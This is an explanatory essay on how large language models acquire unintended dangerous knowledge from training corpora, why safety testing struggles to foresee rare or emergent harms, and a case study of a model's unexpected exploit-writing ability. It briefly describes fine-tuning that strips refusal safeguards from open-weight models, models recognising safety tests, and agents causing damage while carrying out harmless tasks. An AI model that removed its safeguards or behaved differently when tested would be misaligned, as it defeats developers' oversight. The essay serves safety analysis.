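# Unintended dangerous knowledge in AI training data, and why broad capability makes catastrophic risks hard to foresee

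## How a model comes to know things nobody chose to teach it

A large language model is a computer program that learns to write text, including computer code, from a collection of existing text called its training corpus. For the leading systems, the corpus includes a large part of the public web, along with scientific papers, books and software. Some of that material could help a person make a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. A model can learn it along with the rest, and its developers may neither want this nor notice it.

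Most of the dangerous information in training data is dual-use, meaning that it serves legitimate work but can also help someone cause harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 independent experts wrote at the prompting of governments, gives the example of research that benefits healthcare but could also help a weapons programme. Both a virologist and someone who wants to spread a virus need to understand why it spreads, so deleting a few malicious documents would not solve the problem.

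### What goes into a corpus

Most of the text comes from the web, and much of that comes through one small organisation. Common Crawl, a nonprofit with about 18 staff, has automatically copied web pages since 2008 and gives the copies away. Its *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) describes a two-week crawl that collected 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, with 0.7 billion of the addresses new to the crawler. A Mozilla Foundation study cited by Common Crawl looked at 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 and found that at least 64% were trained on filtered versions of Common Crawl's data.

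Developers also add other sources. *Dolma* (2024), an open corpus, combined web pages with academic papers, code, Wikipedia and out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a recent Korean model, lists books and synthetic text (text that other models wrote). A corpus can therefore contain knowledge that another model learned from its own training data.

Few developers publish the details of their training data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit laboratory, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the corpus behind the Olmo 3 models almost step by step. It gives the corpus's size in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model handles as single units.

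| Source | Tokens | Documents | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages from Common Crawl | 4.51 trillion | 3.15 billion | 76.1% |
| Academic PDFs | 805 billion | 83.8 million | 13.6% |
| Code from GitHub | 409 billion | 526 million | 6.89% |
| Web pages on mathematics | 152 billion | 95.5 million | 2.56% |
| Research papers in LaTeX | 50.8 billion | 9.1 million | 0.86% |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 2.51 billion | 4.24 million | 0.04% |
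| Total | 5.93 trillion | 3.87 billion | 100% |

(Token counts depend on how one cuts up the text. *SwaFlow* (2026), which reuses this corpus with a different tokenizer, arrives at 6.35 trillion.)

A person reading 250 words a minute without sleeping would need more than 30,000 years to get through the training data, assuming three quarters of a word per token, so programs filter it instead. Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion web documents. Automatic rules removed spam, adult sites, pages of the wrong length, pages full of symbols and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing copies and near-copies left 9.7 billion. Classifiers then sorted these into 24 broad topics and sorted each topic into 20 tiers of quality, based roughly on how closely a page resembled good answers and explanations the team had chosen as examples. A clear page on toxicology would pass all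 these filters and land in a high tier.

The team did screen the academic PDFs for one kind of harmful content, private personal data, but it used one language model to check only the first page of each document and another to check only the first 5,000 characters.

People may be able to find out what is in a corpus even if nobody reads it all. In *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025), Stella Biderman, who directs the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, rejects the "story" that the data are "unfathomably large" and so beyond anyone's knowledge, which she attributes especially to OpenAI. She has a point, because a program can check every document against a list of words. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study Biderman co-wrote, screened a corpus for biology of concern in about a day and a half. But such a search finds only what somebody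 thought to look for, and it identifies documents rather than what a model learns from them.

### What prediction rewards

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the text in its corpus. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training program computes a penalty, −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is 1 bit for a probability of one half and 10 bits for a probability of 1 in 1,024. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to reduce the penalty. The process repeats over trillions of tokens.

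Learning anything that makes the next token less surprising lowers the model's penalty, whether it is grammar, the fact that Paris is in France, or the way chemists set out a procedure. The penalty depends only on *p*, so learning a dangerous pattern lowers it in the same way as learning a useful one. A model that has learned the patterns of a dangerous subject predicts documents on that subject better than a model that has not, so training pushes models to learn those patterns.

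A language model is too small to store its whole training corpus, so we can't find out what it knows just by cataloguing the documents. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) trained hundreds of small models, some of them on random strings, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. GPT-type models stored at most about 3.6 bits per parameter. Morris and colleagues give the example of a modern system with 8 billion parameters and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, or about 7 terabytes. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold 3.6 gigabytes, around one part in two thousand. This is an extrapolation, since their largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, but even with ten times that capacity the system could hold only a small fraction of its corpus. With real text, Morris and colleagues found that models memorise particular passages until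 their capacity fills, then start to replace them with general patterns that they can reuse.

Much of what a model knows is what many documents have in common, and this can include abilities that no author set out to teach. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (August 2026) describes a harmless example. The team traced social reasoning, roughly the ability to work out what is going on between people, back to the training text and found that writing rich in dialogue and personal relations had an outsized influence. Presumably few of the people who wrote that text were trying to teach social reasoning.

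Dangerous knowledge is "unintended" here in the sense that developers choose the corpus but not each thing the model learns from it. Even the choice of corpus is partly automatic. To set the proportions of their mix, Ettinger and colleagues trained many tiny models on different blends of topics, fitted equations that predict test performance from the blend, and took the blend with the best predicted average. That blend gave far more weight to science, mathematics, technology and software than those subjects have on the web. People decided which tests to use, but the procedure never required anyone to decide whether the model should learn a given piece of virology.

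Knowledge can be unintended without being unforeseeable. A developer who includes 80 million academic documents in a training corpus can foresee that the model will learn a lot of biology, including dual-use parts, even if they can't say which parts.

A model trained on a narrower corpus would learn less, and for some purposes it would be good enough. But the leading developers want general models. The most ambitious version of that goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still defined as hypothetical. It is hard to pursue that kind of generality while leaving most subjects out of the training data.

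### What a model can do and what it tends to do

A model can "know" something in two senses, much as a student can pass an exam from memory or with the book open. Some knowledge is learned in pretraining and stored in the model's parameters. Other knowledge is in the prompt, because a user pasted in a document or a search tool fetched one. The difference matters in practice because O'Brien and colleagues found that models built to lack certain biological knowledge could still use it when it was supplied in the prompt.

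Capability is what a model can do when it tries or is asked, and propensity is what it tends to do. Neither follows from the other, because a model may be able to write a fraudulent email but hardly ever do so, or may readily attempt chemistry but get it wrong.

Stored knowledge also does not amount to capability by itself. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports, from earlier work in the same series, that models that easily retrieve stored facts still struggle to compare or classify them unless they write them down first. Once the facts are written down, the model can reason over text in front of it, which is easier. Many recent systems routinely write out intermediate steps, so this limitation probably offers less protection than it once did.

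Post-training follows pretraining and shapes how a model behaves. Much of it is fine-tuning, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of data, such as examples of good answers. For the larger Olmo 3 model, post-training took about nine days, compared with 47 for everything before it. Developers usually use this stage to teach a model to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with a weapon.

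Refusal is a propensity, and there is decent evidence that teaching a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares the internal workings of models before and after post-training. The researchers asked a model whether a true statement ("The city of Paris is in France") was true, then asked the same about a false statement that differed only in the city. They then copied the model's internal state at a single point from the true run into the false run. If this pushed the answer from "false" towards "true", that point carried some of the fact. They repeated this across points and statements to map where the model keeps such facts. For Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the maps before and after post-training correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven sets of statements. Copying internal states from the original model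 into the post-trained one also nearly always worked. Post-training did change the handling of refusal.

These were simple facts, mostly about cities, numbers and translations, in models of modest size, and it would be useful to see the same for something closer to a laboratory protocol. Research on fine-tuning supplies part of the missing evidence. O'Brien and colleagues review attempts to make safeguards survive further training, and report that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, often fewer, consistently undo the existing ones. This looks much more like uncovering an ability than teaching one from nothing, because it takes so little training and because models that never acquired the knowledge resist this fine-tuning far longer. Jain and colleagues, in a 2023 paper that O'Brien and colleagues quote, call what fine-tuning adds a "wrapper" around largely unchanged capabilities.

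Post-training may still erase some knowledge by accident. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) compares almost 30 post-trained models with their earlier versions, across close to 100 subject areas, to find what knowledge was lost. But there is no reason to expect accidental losses to fall on the dangerous material, so a developer could hardly rely on them.

Adding abilities late also seems to be hard. *Physics of Language Models* describes a model whose pretraining included only error-free solutions to mathematics problems. It did not learn to correct mistakes, and post-training came too late to teach it. This is in slight tension with the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reports that recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Both can be true if post-training mostly sharpens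 and combines what the model learned in pretraining. In that case, the pretraining corpus matters even for abilities that first appear after post-training.

This problem is most serious for open-weight models, whose learned parameters anyone can download, run and alter. A company that keeps the parameters private can screen questions and answers, regardless of what the model picked up in training. Once the parameters are public, anyone with a modest budget can train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, and nobody can recall the copies already downloaded.

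### Three routes from corpus to harm

The simplest way a model's dangerous knowledge could cause harm is that someone asks for it, the model provides it, and the person acts on it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not exclude the possibility that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. They had not shown that the models would do so. Much of the same information is already on the web, so the risk depends on uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than with the other resources they have. The difficulty of obtaining materials may stop them anyway, though according to the report it is hard to determine how often it would.

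A model's knowledge can also cause harm without anyone reading an answer, because an AI agent can act on that knowledge directly. An agent is a model equipped with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. In one competition that the same experts cite, an agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. That ability helps owners secure their software, but it could also help attackers break in. When an agent causes damage, the person in charge may have intended it, or may have set a harmless task that the agent carried out in a damaging way, in which case there was no harmful request to refuse.

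The remaining route is through text that changes what the model tends to do, even if it contains no dangerous information. In September 2026, Ai2 described how the company Goodfire traced unwanted behaviour in a model back to individual training examples. Those examples came from post-training, where the data is meant to shape behaviour, so the link is not too surprising. Separate experiments are needed to find out whether ordinary pretraining text has the same effect, particularly the growing amount of writing about AI systems and how they misbehave. If it does, a filter that looks for weapons research will not catch it.

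## Arguments that breadth hides danger, and the arguments against

A filter for weapons research will also miss any danger that no single document contains. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told University of Toronto Magazine that AGI systems bring a risk of "misuse in areas they weren't specifically designed for". Four arguments support this worry: facts that are harmless apart may be dangerous together, there are too many combinations to test, tests that find no problem prove little about rare events, and abilities can appear suddenly as models grow. Each is partly right, but none shows that a given model contains an unknown danger.

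### Harmless facts that are dangerous together

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. Several of the types he listed bear on training data. A data hazard is a specific item, such as the blueprint of a bomb. An idea hazard is a general idea that is enough to lead a capable person to something dangerous, even without details. An attention hazard comes from pointing out which pieces of public knowledge are especially potent, which can help an adversary who faces what Bostrom calls "a vast search task" among countless ways to do harm. A development hazard arises when progress in a field makes people more capable in general and some of them later use this to do damage. Bostrom gives the example of biological weapons, whose makers would draw on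 virology, medicine, genetics and biochemistry.

Filters can catch data hazards fairly well because someone can describe what to look for. Idea hazards are harder to catch because an idea may take up only one sentence in a review article. An attention hazard need not be in the corpus at all. Every document might be public and harmless, and the harm might come from a model picking out the three that matter. This weakens the defence that "it's all on the web already".

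Bostrom's typology catalogues information hazards, but he explicitly declines to estimate how common or serious the harms are. He also thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the information's benefits may far outweigh its harms and ignorance has dangers of its own.

There is better evidence that facts really do combine. In 1986 Don Swanson, an information scientist at the University of Chicago, introduced the idea of "undiscovered public knowledge", meaning conclusions that follow from published work but that nobody has published. His best-known case concerns Raynaud's disease, which restricts blood flow to the fingers and toes. Swanson (1987), in *Two medical literatures that are logically but not bibliographically connected*, compared 34 articles on blood changes that might relieve Raynaud's with 25 articles on how fish oil affects the blood. *A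 systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* sets out the reasoning:

1. Patients with Raynaud's tend to have unusually viscous blood, and their platelets tend to clump together.
2. Fish oil contains a fatty acid that reduces both viscosity and clumping.
3. So fish oil might help patients with Raynaud's.

Anyone who read both sets of articles could have drawn the conclusion, but apparently nobody had. The two groups of researchers had not cited each other, and nobody else had cited them together.

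A trial then gave the conclusion reasonable support. In *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989), DiGiacomo, Kremer and Shah gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil and timed how long their fingers could be exposed to cold before blood flow stopped. After six weeks, the median time in the fish-oil group had risen from about 31 minutes to about 47. Among patients with the primary form of the condition, which no other disease causes, the researchers could no longer bring on an attack in five of the 11 who took fish oil, compared with one of the nine who took olive oil. Patients with the secondary form did not benefit. In *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (1989), Swanson wrote that an early report of the trial supported his main point.

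It did, but the medical result was modest and few people followed it up. Fifteen years after the trial, Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, searched for papers on fish oil and Raynaud's and found only five. Three were about text mining, including Swanson's original, and one was the trial itself. The fifth found no significant effect in patients whose Raynaud's came with a particular blood disorder.

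So combining the two literatures produced a hypothesis worth testing, and testing it took patients, equipment and months of work. A dangerous combination of facts in biology would presumably need similar testing, since a connection that a model was the first to make might still fail in the laboratory. This is less reassuring in computer security, where an attacker can often try out an idea in minutes.

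Combining published findings can also reveal a harm. *Undiscovered Public Knowledge* (Swanson and Smalheiser, 1996) gives the example of indomethacin, a drug that seemed to protect against Alzheimer's disease. Swanson and Smalheiser noticed an indirect link suggesting that it might instead make some patients' thinking worse, and they alerted neuroscientists. They were trying to protect patients, but their method isn't limited to benign uses.

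### More combinations than anyone can test

Swanson and Smalheiser thought that the real "information explosion" in science was a "combinatorial explosion" of connections that nobody intended or noticed. If a model has learned 100 fields, there are 4,950 possible pairs of fields and 161,700 possible triples. An expert who spent a day on each triple would need about 440 years. Dividing the same knowledge into 1,000 topics gives more than 166 million triples.

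Testers can automate a lot of this, and can easily put 161,700 questions to a model. But somebody first has to turn each combination, such as "virology, statistics and shipping", into a task that uses all three subjects. Somebody also has to recognise a dangerous answer, and if the danger is really new, there is no answer key to check against.

However, most combinations are harmless, because many fields have nothing useful to add to each other and the connections that do exist are usually too general to be useful. Wren's program processed 12.9 million records of medical papers and linked any two of 112,805 genes, diseases, drugs and other terms that appeared in the same record. It found 10.9 million direct links, about 0.17% of the possible pairs. But indirect links were, in Wren's words, "extraordinarily abundant", because almost everything in medicine is connected through general terms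 like blood. Fish oil, whose link to Raynaud's made Swanson famous, ranked 1,025th among the terms indirectly linked to Raynaud's by number of shared connections, and 1,512th by one of the measures Wren was testing. Somebody working down either list would have had to look at more than a thousand other candidates first.

Even informative connections are usually useful or merely interesting. A connection is catastrophic only if it also points to something that would harm many people, that someone could carry out with materials they can get, and that existing defences would not stop.

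Counting the 161,700 triples doesn't show how many are dangerous, because nobody knows what fraction are. If one in 1,000 is dangerous, there are about 160 dangerous triples, and if one in a million is, there are probably none.

Testers can also narrow the search. Suppose they already consider five of the 100 fields dangerous and test only combinations that include at least one of them. That leaves 485 pairs and 23,285 triples, reductions of 90% and 86%. They would miss any dangerous combinations made up entirely of fields that seem harmless, which are the ones that worry people like Grosse most. There may be very few of these, but this too is a guess.

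An attacker has to search the same large number of possible combinations as a tester. Swanson and Smalheiser reported seven worked examples after ten years of looking, and they stressed that recognising a connection that matters takes a lot of expertise. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*, a review of the field that Swanson started, found that later researchers nearly always evaluated their methods by replicating his earliest findings. They would probably have done this less if new discoveries had been easy to make. However, an attacker needs to find only one dangerous combination, while a tester has to find them all before declaring a model safe.

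This search was slow because it required expertise, and the main question is whether AI models can supply it. If they can judge which combinations matter, the search gets faster for attackers and testers alike. The evidence is mixed so far. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended research on AI, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. Finding a new danger in biology looks more like open-ended research than like proving a theorem, because no program can check the answer. A software flaw is much easier to check, so unexpected combinations will probably turn up in software first.

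### What a clean test record proves

Suppose the testers do know what to look for, run 3,000 tests and see no failure. Statisticians have a quick way to work out what this proves, called the rule of three. Let *p* be the probability that the model fails on any one use, and let *n* be the number of independent tests. The probability of seeing no failures at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this probability to 5%:

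(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 3,000 tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1%, but a rate of 0.1% would still mean a million failures in a billion uses.

| Clean tests | Upper bound on the failure rate (95% confidence) | Failures this still allows in a billion uses |
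|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 million |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10,000 |
| 3 billion | 0.0000001% | 1 |

These are upper bounds, and the true rate could be zero. The rule is often used in drug safety, where a trial may be too small to reveal a rare side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators require it for side effects not seen in a trial, and warns that it can make these look more common than they are. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone who reads that a drug had no serious side effects to ask how hard the researchers looked. The equivalent question for an AI test is how hard the testers tried to bring out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation.

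The calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of everything people will ever ask the model, which is almost never true. Developers often pick prompts that are especially likely to cause trouble, so the failure rate in ordinary use may be far below the bound. The tests may also leave out the situations where the model fails. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) gives the example of a commercial tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

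Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI argue in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) that the usual safety tests are too narrow and unrepresentative, and that models can often recognise them as tests. To get closer to real use, they took old ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user message, and had a new model write the next reply. They then compared the rate of misbehaviour in these replies with the rate after the model's release. For types of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing tests.

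This is an improvement, but it doesn't get close to one in a billion. Williams and colleagues predicted that one kind of misbehaviour would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 replies, but it occurred 35.2 times. They attributed this 21-fold error mainly to an imperfect copy of the model's working environment. For the newest model, their forecasts were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Their threshold for detecting new kinds of misbehaviour was about 0.003%, so a problem could occur nearly 30,000 times in a billion replies and stay below it. Old conversations also can't contain the misuse that people will attempt only once a more capable model exists.

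Researchers can also try to extrapolate from common events to rare ones. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out that developers test with hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. For each test query, they estimated the probability of a bad answer, even if the model had mostly answered well. They then measured how the highest of these probabilities rose as they added queries, and extended the trend. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. But they checked the method only over increases of up to a thousandfold, and going from a thousand tests to a billion uses is a millionfold increase. They also based the trend line on only the ten highest values, and explicitly assumed that the test queries come from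 the same distribution as real ones.

Another way to estimate the probability of a rare event is to break it into steps. If one prompt in ten produces a somewhat bad answer, one in ten of those produces a worse one, and one in ten of those produces a worse one still, then three steps reach an event with a probability of one in 1,000 without thousands of random tests. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used this method with as few as 200 tests of a model to estimate how often answers run on far too long or repeat themselves. These faults are easy to score by degrees. Dangerous insights might not come in degrees, which would make them harder to measure this way. The study's prompts were also artificial, and the researchers warn against reading the results as estimates of how often something happens in real use.

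The failure rate is an imperfect measure of the risk from dangerous knowledge. A million bad answers would not cause a million disasters, since most would go to people who would never act on them. But someone who wants to cause harm will rephrase the question, try again and keep whatever works, so a low average rate protects us less from them than from other users. One clear success is also enough to show that a model has a capability, while even many failed attempts to elicit it may only mean that the testers asked badly. The rule of three is a good reason to distrust a clean record, but it doesn't measure how much danger remains.

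### Smooth averages and sudden jumps

Developers would worry less about gaps in testing if they could predict a model's abilities before training it. They can predict its average performance quite well. As they increase a model's size, data and training computation, its average error in predicting the next token falls along a smooth curve. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022) points out that particular abilities do not always follow such a curve. It cites GPT-3, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2020. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters added three-digit numbers correctly less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion-parameter version got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter version got 80%.

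Wei and colleagues collected dozens of similar cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. If arithmetic can appear this way, perhaps a dangerous ability can too, and a developer would find out only after training the model.

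Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps come from how the tests are scored. Suppose a task has ten steps and an answer counts only if every step is right. A model that gets each step right 50% of the time will complete the task about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per step it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 95% it succeeds 60% of the time. Steady improvement on each step therefore produces a score that stays near zero and then rises sharply. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for arithmetic answers that were nearly right, the scores rose gradually instead. They also found that more than 92% of the apparent cases of emergence in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, involved two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

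This explains well why the graphs look as they do, but it is less reassuring about danger than people sometimes think. In real life, all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate. A break-in that needs ten steps fails if any step fails, so steady improvement in each step can still produce a sudden change in what an attacker can do. The reply does show that developers could see such a change coming if they measured the steps, but they would have to know which task to break into steps.

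Later work supports neither side completely. Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), compared models by their prediction penalty instead of their size. On some tasks, performance stayed at the level of guessing until the penalty fell below a threshold, then began to improve. This happened even with smoother scoring, which suggests that some thresholds are real. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024), Schaeffer and other colleagues found that multiple-choice scores are also hard to forecast because you need to predict how much probability the model will give to the specific wrong answers offered, as well as to the right one.

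Forecasting has also improved. Snell and colleagues, in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024), fine-tuned small models on a task the models could not yet do. The ability then appeared in weaker models than it otherwise would have, which gave the researchers early data to extrapolate from. In some cases they could predict whether an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computation. That would give a developer useful warning, provided that someone had already identified the ability and collected examples of it.

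### Whether general scores give warning

The best argument against the claim that abilities are unpredictable is that a model that is good at one thing is usually good at others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), compared the results of about 100 public models on standard tests. A single underlying dimension accounted for roughly 80% of the variation in the scores, and three accounted for about 97%.

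They then used these few dimensions to predict more complicated abilities. Several abilities that other researchers had called emergent followed a smooth S-shaped curve, and results from weaker models predicted how stronger ones would do. They could also predict how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent from simpler, non-agent tests. If dangerous abilities behave the same way, a developer could forecast them from general scores.

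That condition is very uncertain, because these tests measured ordinary skills such as reasoning, mathematics and programming. The forecast should work better for dangerous abilities that depend mostly on general skill, as much hacking probably does, than for those that depend on particular facts. O'Brien and colleagues built models without certain biological knowledge, which shows that a developer can separate such knowledge from general ability. A general score alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a model has it.

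Fitting a curve for an ability also requires a test of that ability and weaker models' scores on it. Ruan and colleagues had both for each ability they studied, but nobody has them for an ability no one has thought to test. Their result still gives a rough warning. If a new model is much better than its predecessors at nearly everything developers measure, it is probably also better at some things they don't measure. I think this is a reason for more caution with generally capable models, even though the finding comes from people arguing that abilities are predictable.

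### Limiting harm without foreseeing it

Even if a model has a dangerous ability that nobody predicted, whether this leads to a catastrophe depends on the world outside the model. Kapoor and colleagues argue that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on progress in AI itself. They see institutions as an important source of stability, though they think these need serious reform, and call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks.

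They hold this view even though they expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right about availability, one careful developer can't protect everyone by keeping dangerous knowledge out of its own models. Brian Jackson (2026) makes a related case in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for the research organisation RAND. He thinks damaging AI incidents may become a persistent feature of life, so that AI's value to a country will depend on how much benefit is left after losses from accidents and misuse.

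Resilience is attractive because it works against whole classes of harm. A hospital with good offline backups can recover its files whether the attacker used a known trick or a combination of ideas that no tester had imagined. A health service that spots outbreaks early doesn't need to know in advance which fields of science somebody might combine to cause one.

But slow institutions do less to hold back people who want to cause harm. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, an essay defending the view of AI as a normal technology, concedes that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A company may take years to reorganize around a new model, while a criminal can start using it the same day. The essay argues that the risk of misuse depends on whether a given ability helps attackers or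 defenders more, and on how much resilience society builds.

Resilience still requires some foresight. Backups and disease surveillance take years to fund and set up, so someone has to decide which kinds of harm to prepare for, even without knowing which ability will cause them. Resilience also helps most when people can recover from the initial harm. A hospital can restore its files, but a health service that detects an epidemic early can only limit further deaths.

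## Dangerous abilities observed in frontier models

Unexpected abilities may tend to appear in software first, and a well-documented case from 2026 is a good example. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, found that its new general-purpose model, Claude Mythos Preview, could attack software far better than its predecessors. On 7 April the company announced the model and said it would not release it to the public.

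### What Anthropic expected and what it found

Breaking into a program usually takes two steps. The attacker finds a flaw, known as a vulnerability, and then writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to do something the program's makers never meant to allow. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, recall that a month earlier Anthropic had described its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, as "far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them". Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way another 29 times.

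According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which describes the model's abilities and safety tests, early signs during training pointed to very strong general capabilities. The company was worried enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour safety review before letting staff use an early version widely. The review was meant to make sure the model wouldn't damage Anthropic's own systems, but the leap in hacking ability emerged from testing.

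When researchers told it to, Mythos Preview found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and wrote exploits for them. The oldest flaw that Carlini and colleagues mention was 27 years old. The model reported thousands of flaws that it rated as high or critical in severity. Professional security testers checked 198 of these reports and gave 89% of them the same severity rating as the model. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a working one the next morning. This suggests that the model could make up for missing expertise, although software engineers at an AI company are not typical novices.

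Anthropic explains that in the Firefox test, Mythos Preview attacked only one component of the browser, without several of the protections that normally surround it. Almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws, so the 181 successes show that the model could do a few difficult things very reliably, not that it found 181 different attacks. When the testers removed those two flaws, Mythos Preview still did better than earlier models. Overall, it could exploit four different flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and not consistently.

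Anthropic's older tests showed a much less dramatic change. On CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce known flaws from a rough description, the score rose from 67% to 83%. On a set of 35 hacking puzzles, Mythos Preview solved every puzzle on every attempt, so the puzzles could no longer measure its ability. Someone who followed only these scores would have seen a decent improvement and missed the change from almost never writing a working exploit to doing it routinely. Steady progress can produce a sudden jump in this way, as discussed in the debate on emergent abilities.

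### Where the ability came from

Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model to do any of this. They call the new abilities "a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy", and add that the same improvements make the model better at repairing flaws. This is plausible, since someone who understands a program well enough to fix it has learned much of what they need to break it, and Anthropic certainly wanted a model that was good at programming.

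The ability also can't be simple recall. A model tested on published flaws may have read the answers during training, so Carlini and colleagues turned to flaws that nobody had reported. No document in the training data could have described these flaws, so a model could find them only by working them out.

The model presumably recognised new flaws partly because its training data included a great deal of code, as well as writing about older flaws. A filter for descriptions of the new flaws would have found nothing to remove.

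Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits*, come even closer to the worry about combinations. They were most concerned that Mythos Preview could turn flaws into building blocks and join them into a complete attack. However, these building blocks were already known to be dangerous, and human experts join them in the same way professionally. This is therefore weaker evidence for the more worrying idea that fields that each seem harmless may be dangerous together.

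It is much harder to say which data or part of the training produced the ability. Anthropic describes the training data in general terms, as a private mix of public web text, other datasets and synthetic text, with duplicates removed and some filtering by classifiers. An outsider can't tell from this how much of the data was about hacking.

If Anthropic's account is right, we can rule out the simplest explanation, that the model was deliberately trained to hack. Several other explanations remain. The training data may have included more security material than before, or post-training on programming tasks may have rewarded the model for finding bugs. The model may also have become more capable overall, through more computation or better methods.

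Some evidence points to a general improvement. Anthropic combines results from hundreds of tests into a single score and tracks it from one model to the next. With Mythos Preview included, the recent rise was 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep as the earlier one, depending on where the company divided the two periods. Mythos Preview's own score is uncertain because few of the tests were hard enough for it. Based on interviews with the people involved, Anthropic attributes the gains it can identify to advances by its human researchers, but it concedes that it can't support this well in public because the details are sensitive.

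The explanation fits what we know, but we can't test it with a case like this. Testing it would require two models trained in the same way, except that one model's training data left out writing about attacks. The Chinese company Moonshot removed this kind of material when it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro.

### The decision to restrict access

Anthropic instead gave the model to a limited group. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, and extends access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use. It expected other models to have similar abilities soon, and wanted defenders to find and repair as many flaws as possible first.

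Anthropic has a voluntary policy for catastrophic risks, which sets out in advance the abilities that call for extra precautions. In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic says that this policy did not require it to hold the model back. The company judged that catastrophic risk remained low in the areas the policy covers, such as chemical and biological weapons. The policy is aimed at the most extreme harms, so this may be partly by design. Even so, the company's written rules would not have covered the danger that kept the model off the market, so people had to notice it and decide to act.

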